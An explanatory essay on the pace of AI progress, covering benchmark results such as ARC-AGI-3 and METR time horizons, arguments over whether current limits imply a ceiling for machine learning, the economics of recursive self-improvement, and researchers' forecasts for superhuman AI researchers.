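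OpenAI's own figures suggest something similar about longer tasks. In September the company said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. That share excludes failed tasks, so if agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 30% without help. The company measured this on its own work, with no outside check, but it had little reason to exaggerate how much help its system needed.

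### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to find out how each game works and what the goal is. People can complete all the games. At the launch in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%, and in July Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. GPT-6 Astra later got two different scores on a single day, 62.7% and 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

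The two scores come from different *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the test. A language model doesn't retain earlier requests by itself, so before each move the harness must supply any earlier information the model will use. ARC Prize's Standard harness returns the notes the model saved. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses the older parts when the record gets long.

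Suppose the model tries a red tile, sees a door open, and works out that blue tiles probably close doors. If it writes down only "red opens the door", then under the Standard harness it has to work out the effect of blue tiles again later, while with the Provider Adapter it can continue from where it was. The run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the Standard run, presumably because the model repeated less work.

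The 62.7% figure is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because the Standard harness is the same for all of them. The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people, since human test-takers could remember their own thoughts. ARC Prize reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. This puts it above the typical player but doesn't show how it compares with the best.

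Astra's success on the test is hard to reconcile with the view that transfer is so weak that a model can do only what it has practised. As far as anyone knows, the games were new to Astra, though part of its success may be near transfer from similar games.

### Has progress been smooth?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, could support the view that AI will pass smoothly through the human level. The best score was about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023, 142 for o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Since September 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 points a year without any obvious jump. But over much the same period, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to 62.7% within six months, and scores on Tier 4 rose from 5% to 97.6%.

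Both patterns can be true at once. Epoch AI's method assumes that a model of capability C scores roughly

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where s controls how sharply scores rise. With s = 0.5, a model 6 points below the benchmark's difficulty scores about 5%, and a model 6 points above it scores about 95%. At 14 points a year, capability covers those 12 points in a little over ten months. The benchmark looks like a sudden breakthrough although the underlying capability has grown at a constant rate.

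Averaging can also hide real jumps. In the following invented example, each skill improves suddenly or not at all.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 10 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Programming | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Geometry | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Bookkeeping | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Average | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 |

The average rises by exactly 20 points a year, but nothing in the table gives a reason to think that bookkeeping will improve, so the bottom row alone can't show that the system will reach 90 at every skill in the fifth year. A system that scored 70 at each skill would also average 70, but it would be useful for quite different jobs. A steady index is therefore decent evidence that AI research as a whole has kept up its pace, but poor evidence that any particular skill will improve on schedule.

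Real models have gaps of this kind. As noze points out, Astra comes last on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard questions from many academic subjects, in the same tables where it gets near-perfect scores on several other tests. Computer use has lagged well behind programming.

METR's time horizons measure the length of task that a model completes half the time. They use one scale from seconds to days, which may make them a better guide to how smooth progress has been, but METR's tasks are too short to give reliable figures above 16 hours. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR later found that a modelling choice had inflated recent values by up to a fifth, which is small compared with this growth. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least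 16 hours.

For example, suppose that the longest tasks in a test take people 16 hours and a model completes 70% of them. The model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so it must be longer than 16 hours, but the test has no tasks that long. If the odds of failure grow by a factor of e^0.6 each time task length doubles, the horizon is about 43 hours. If they grow by a factor of e, it is about 29 hours. This small change in the assumed growth rate changes the estimate by 14 hours, and we can't tell from the data which rate is right.

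METR could therefore have missed a sudden jump or a slowdown among the strongest models of 2026. To detect one, it would need tasks that take people several days or weeks, and skilled people willing to do them so that it could measure how long they take. Such tasks would probably also require more of the judgement that the agents lacked in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which would make them harder to mark.

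## Whether limits of current systems show a ceiling for machine learning

AI systems still do badly at some things that people do well, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. Critics sometimes conclude from such failures that machines will never surpass people in every domain. To get there, they have to make three claims:

1. This model can't do the task.
2. The method that trained it can't produce a model that does.
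3. No method of machine learning can.

Evidence for one of these claims is often no evidence for the next.

### From one failed test to machine learning as a whole

A low score shows that a model can't do a task only if nothing else explains the score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same day, so anyone who had seen only the lower score would have underestimated the model. A lack of commercial use is even weaker evidence that a model can't do a task. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that the consequences of errors explain many of the gaps between the jobs where AI agents work well and those where they don't. An agent that is right 95% of the time may be good enough to draft replies to customers but not to pay invoices, even if it is equally accurate at both.

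A claim that a training method has a limit needs evidence from more than one model, since a larger model trained in the same way might succeed. Scores that stayed flat over several generations of models would be good evidence if developers had been trying to raise them. A proof would also be good evidence, but it holds only under its assumptions. Zhang and colleagues proved that a perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 can't beat its best teacher, then trained imitators that beat their best teacher when sampled at a lower temperature. The ring attack on the Go program KataGo is closer to the evidence needed, because researchers tried three kinds of repair and none removed the weakness. They suspect that self-play causes it, but self-play is only one of many training methods.

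The failure of existing methods can't show that every method will fail, because someone may invent a new one. A claim about machine learning in general needs a limit that applies to any learner. Fano's inequality gives such a limit. It implies that a system that gets too little feedback about what someone wants must sometimes choose wrongly. But a human assistant with the same feedback faces the same limit, and a limit that applies to every learner can't explain why machines would stay below people. Explaining that would require finding a kind of learning that brains can do but computers can't.

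### What the brain proves

The human brain shows that efficient general learning is physically possible. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, uses this point in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, a July 2026 article in Transformer, a news site about AI. He argues that because people learn to drive with a tiny fraction of the practice that Waymo's cars needed, a much better way of learning must exist. This argument assumes that the brain does nothing a computer couldn't do, which is plausible but unproven.

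Knowing that such a learner exists doesn't tell anyone how to build one, or how long it will take. People watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. One speaker in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* thinks evolution gives reason to expect some abilities to be deeply complex, and points out that models with advanced knowledge still fail at simple tasks that depend on context. On this view, everyday good sense could take longer to reproduce than mathematics did. A program that learned like a brain might also run far too slowly on current chips.

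The brain isn't an example of superhuman skill in every domain either, since nobody has that. Machines would need an advantage that brains lack, and the obvious candidate is that they can be copied. Suppose a machine learned exactly as fast as a person and needed 10,000 hours of practice for each of 1,000 professions. One person practising four hours a day would need almost 7,000 years. A thousand copies, each practising a different profession around the clock, would finish in about 14 months. No copy would thereby become better than the best person in its profession, and training would take longer where practice can't be continuous, as in surgery, which requires patients. But if machines learned that efficiently, weak transfer between professions would matter much less.

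### What critics of language models propose instead

Before leaving Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun said that "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs", or large language models. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes his alternative. A model would predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every word or pixel. If a cup falls off a table, LeCun's model would only need to predict that the cup ends up on the floor, while a model that predicts video has to get the pattern of the carpet right. A second system would act and learn from the results, and it could use the first to try out actions before taking them. A robot running on one such model, Meta's V-JEPA 2, moved objects it had never seen before on command. For now, this kind of planning works only on fairly short, specific tasks.

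Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave an early demonstration of what scale could do in his 2012 work on image recognition, but he objects to relying on scale alone. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and thinks the field is now returning to research, "just with big computers".

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, hold that learning from human data must give way to learning from experience. AlphaZero is the obvious example in their favour. StarCraft is harder for them to explain, because AlphaStar made almost no progress in tests without human games. Zahavy (2026) argues that language models lack a kind of creative inference, a concern similar to the abstraction barrier that Genewein and colleagues describe.

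These are all claims about language models or how developers train them. LeCun's alternative is also a neural network that learns from data, and Silver and Sutton want more reinforcement learning. They criticise one method because they expect another to do better, so people who quote them as evidence of a ceiling on machine learning get their position backwards. Developers also now train language models extensively by trial and error, which is part of what Silver and Sutton want.

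Others expect present methods to be enough. Matthew Barnett, then at Epoch AI, says in the podcast that more computing power, more data and methods such as large-scale reinforcement learning could close the remaining gaps fairly quickly. In a remark included in the blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I*, Dario Amodei says that, judging roughly by the rate of improvement, it looks as though we'll get there by 2026 or 2027. But the post also quotes the former OpenAI researcher John Schulman as saying "it's hard to know what we need."

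The post says that when GPT-4 came out, some people felt that something more was needed. Reasoning models and tool use followed. Both sides can cite this history, because something more did help, but it added to language models rather than replacing them. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. That is a fair reply to the claim that it has already stopped, but it doesn't show that scaling will be enough.

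### Could automated research remove the data limit?

If current systems are limited by how they learn, AI systems might find a better way themselves. Davidson expects automated researchers to begin with software, where they can generate practice problems and check the answers. Once they had an algorithm that learned as efficiently as a person, they might need only a small sample of human work to confirm that it worked in a new field. He also expects money to help, since AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

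Reed replies that learning to do AI research also takes data. That research includes choosing good experiments, coordinating many projects, running enormous computing clusters and making the chips. Much of this knowledge is in people's heads or depends on studies that nobody has run. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, it would take months to record enough data to begin training, and the first attempt would fail. He expects such delays to add several years, so they would not be a permanent barrier.

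The example of chip factories doesn't fit Davidson's argument well, because he needs only a new learning algorithm, and researchers can test one on a small model. Reed's stronger point is that automated researchers will probably be worst at inventing new approaches. John Thickstun of Cornell University similarly says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that attempts so far to have AI models train and improve new ones have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps.

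Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the feedback would have to be. Better AI makes research more productive, research finds methods that need less computation, and those methods produce better AI. Capabilities would keep accelerating, even with no more researchers or computing power, if

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The number of points a model gains on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index when efficiency rises by a factor of 2.7 is c, which is about 6.5 based on past models. The proportional gain in research effort from one extra point is e, and with these values of r and c it has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

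Nobody has measured e properly. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and engineers at Anthropic estimated in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. Meeting the threshold would have taken roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect e to be rising. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, puts the loop further from the threshold, estimating that it would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

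Data could limit the loop in two ways. First, the need for data could slow the research itself. Suppose that building a model takes 50 days of programming and 50 days of collecting examples from specialists. If AI speeds up only the programming, the total can never fall below 50 days, so progress speeds up and then slows. Second, the need for data could slow progress in other fields but not in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research and are all the loop needs, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. AI systems could keep getting better at optimising programs while improving slowly at law, because law still required human examples. They consider this more likely in the near term than a general acceleration. They also allow for Davidson's scenario, in which a narrow system discovers a far more efficient learning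 algorithm and the broad capabilities follow.

METR has the best evidence on how strong the loop is now. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reported in November 2026 that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from using AI in research, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds about this several times and weren't confident.

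The finding is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In informal polls, which METR treats as very weak evidence, employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them 12 times as productive. Even if that estimate is right, it may not pass the tenfold mark, because the gain would be spread over more than 16 points if that model is better than Opus 4.8.

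Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports another objection, that spending on computing power has grown even faster than capabilities. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Both claims could be true if the extra computing power went into running AI assistants rather than training. OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance grew 100-fold in six months.

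METR's estimate concerns well-specified tasks that are easy to check, so it is mainly evidence about narrow capabilities. For messier work, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches a very different result, using figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts he examines predicted. The data come from different companies, so comparing them directly is risky, but the difference is much what we would expect if progress were accelerating only in narrow capabilities.

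### Where three researchers disagree

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked three researchers what technical reason might explain a world without superintelligence in 2036 (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*).

Beren Millidge of Zyphra said that models might become excellent at everything people put into a benchmark or simulation and still fail in the real world. He thinks this unlikely, because reinforcement learning already helps with tasks outside the training set. Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, thought that weak judgement and an inability to check their own work might keep holding models back. He said that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make anyone a hundred times as productive.

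Charlie O'Neill of Baseten asked how far present methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip. He compared AI progress with Moore's law, the long and apparently smooth improvement of computer chips, which depended on a series of separate inventions. In AI, reinforcement learning kept progress going when the gains from predicting text began to shrink. If the next invention is too far from current methods, models trained by those methods may be unable to find it, and progress would level off.

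He also described a practical limit, reported in 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese account of the discussion. After hundreds of small updates by imitation, a model starts to lose general abilities it learned earlier. Reinforcement learning preserves more of these abilities but adds little new knowledge. It is therefore hard for a model to keep learning on the job as an employee does.

The same account gives their forecasts, in years from the time of the discussion.

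| | Schulman | Millidge | O'Neill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remote worker that can carry out complex month-long projects | about 1, with uneven skills | 3 | 1 to 2 |
| AI researchers ten times as productive | 2 | 2 | 5 to 10 |
| Better than top experts at all cognitive work done on a computer | 3 to 4 | about 5 | 5 to 10 |

Schulman and O'Neill differ most on whether AI research is easier to automate than other work. Schulman thinks it is, because so much of it is code and mathematics. O'Neill thinks that automating it is basically equivalent to surpassing the experts at everything, because so many of the world's tasks require continual learning and drawing on a very large amount of context. If he is right, automated research can't be a shortcut to general superintelligence, because the two would arrive at about the same time. Millidge expects gaps even after that, in fields that AI could learn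 but to which nobody has devoted the computing power.

### Limits that fell and arrivals that slipped

Schulman remembers a feeling in OpenAI's early days that predicting the next word would never lead to intelligence. The important parts of a text make up so little of the training loss that they seemed likely to be lost in the noise. This argument about a training method was sensible but wrong. Togelius and his colleagues' claim that a language model would almost certainly fail at an unseen game was also soon overturned. Forecasts of the pace of progress have also been too low. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 15% to 30% in 2026.

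The history of the perceptron, an early neural network from the late 1950s, shows that both optimists and sceptics can misjudge a method's prospects. The New York Times reported that the perceptron's successors would be able to walk, talk, see, write and be conscious of their existence, a promise that was at least sixty years early. By 1971, most of the field had turned to hand-written rules, and a sceptic could have called neural networks a failure, but today's language models descend from them.

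Shivam's *AI singularity explained* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in March 2026 that AGI had effectively been achieved, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI said in July that we are in the singularity. "Singularity" usually refers to runaway self-improvement, which had not happened. Schulman describes a milder form of such premature claims, in which people call a new model AGI and then find it rather dumb after a month.

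*AI 2027* has been wrong in both directions within a year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had raised this to about 75%. In November, after METR's report, their group calculated that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. These figures measure different things, so progress can be behind on one and ahead on the other, but they still show how far a careful forecast can move in nine months.

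### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now expects a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027. The group roughly defines this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes this forecast on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the milestone soonest, had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50%. METR's report was the largest single reason for the change, so the new forecast depends heavily on evidence that outsiders can't inspect.

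thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to it by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Jack Clark of Anthropic, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, gave a 60% chance in May 2026 that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. Barnett's median of 2035 to 2040 is for a much later milestone, economic growth above 5%, and he held it while expecting fast technical progress.

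Forecasters also disagree about how soon broad skill would follow success in AI research. The blogger thezvi expects it to follow quickly, because superhuman AI researchers could build better systems. The AI Futures Project thinks a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, but gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.
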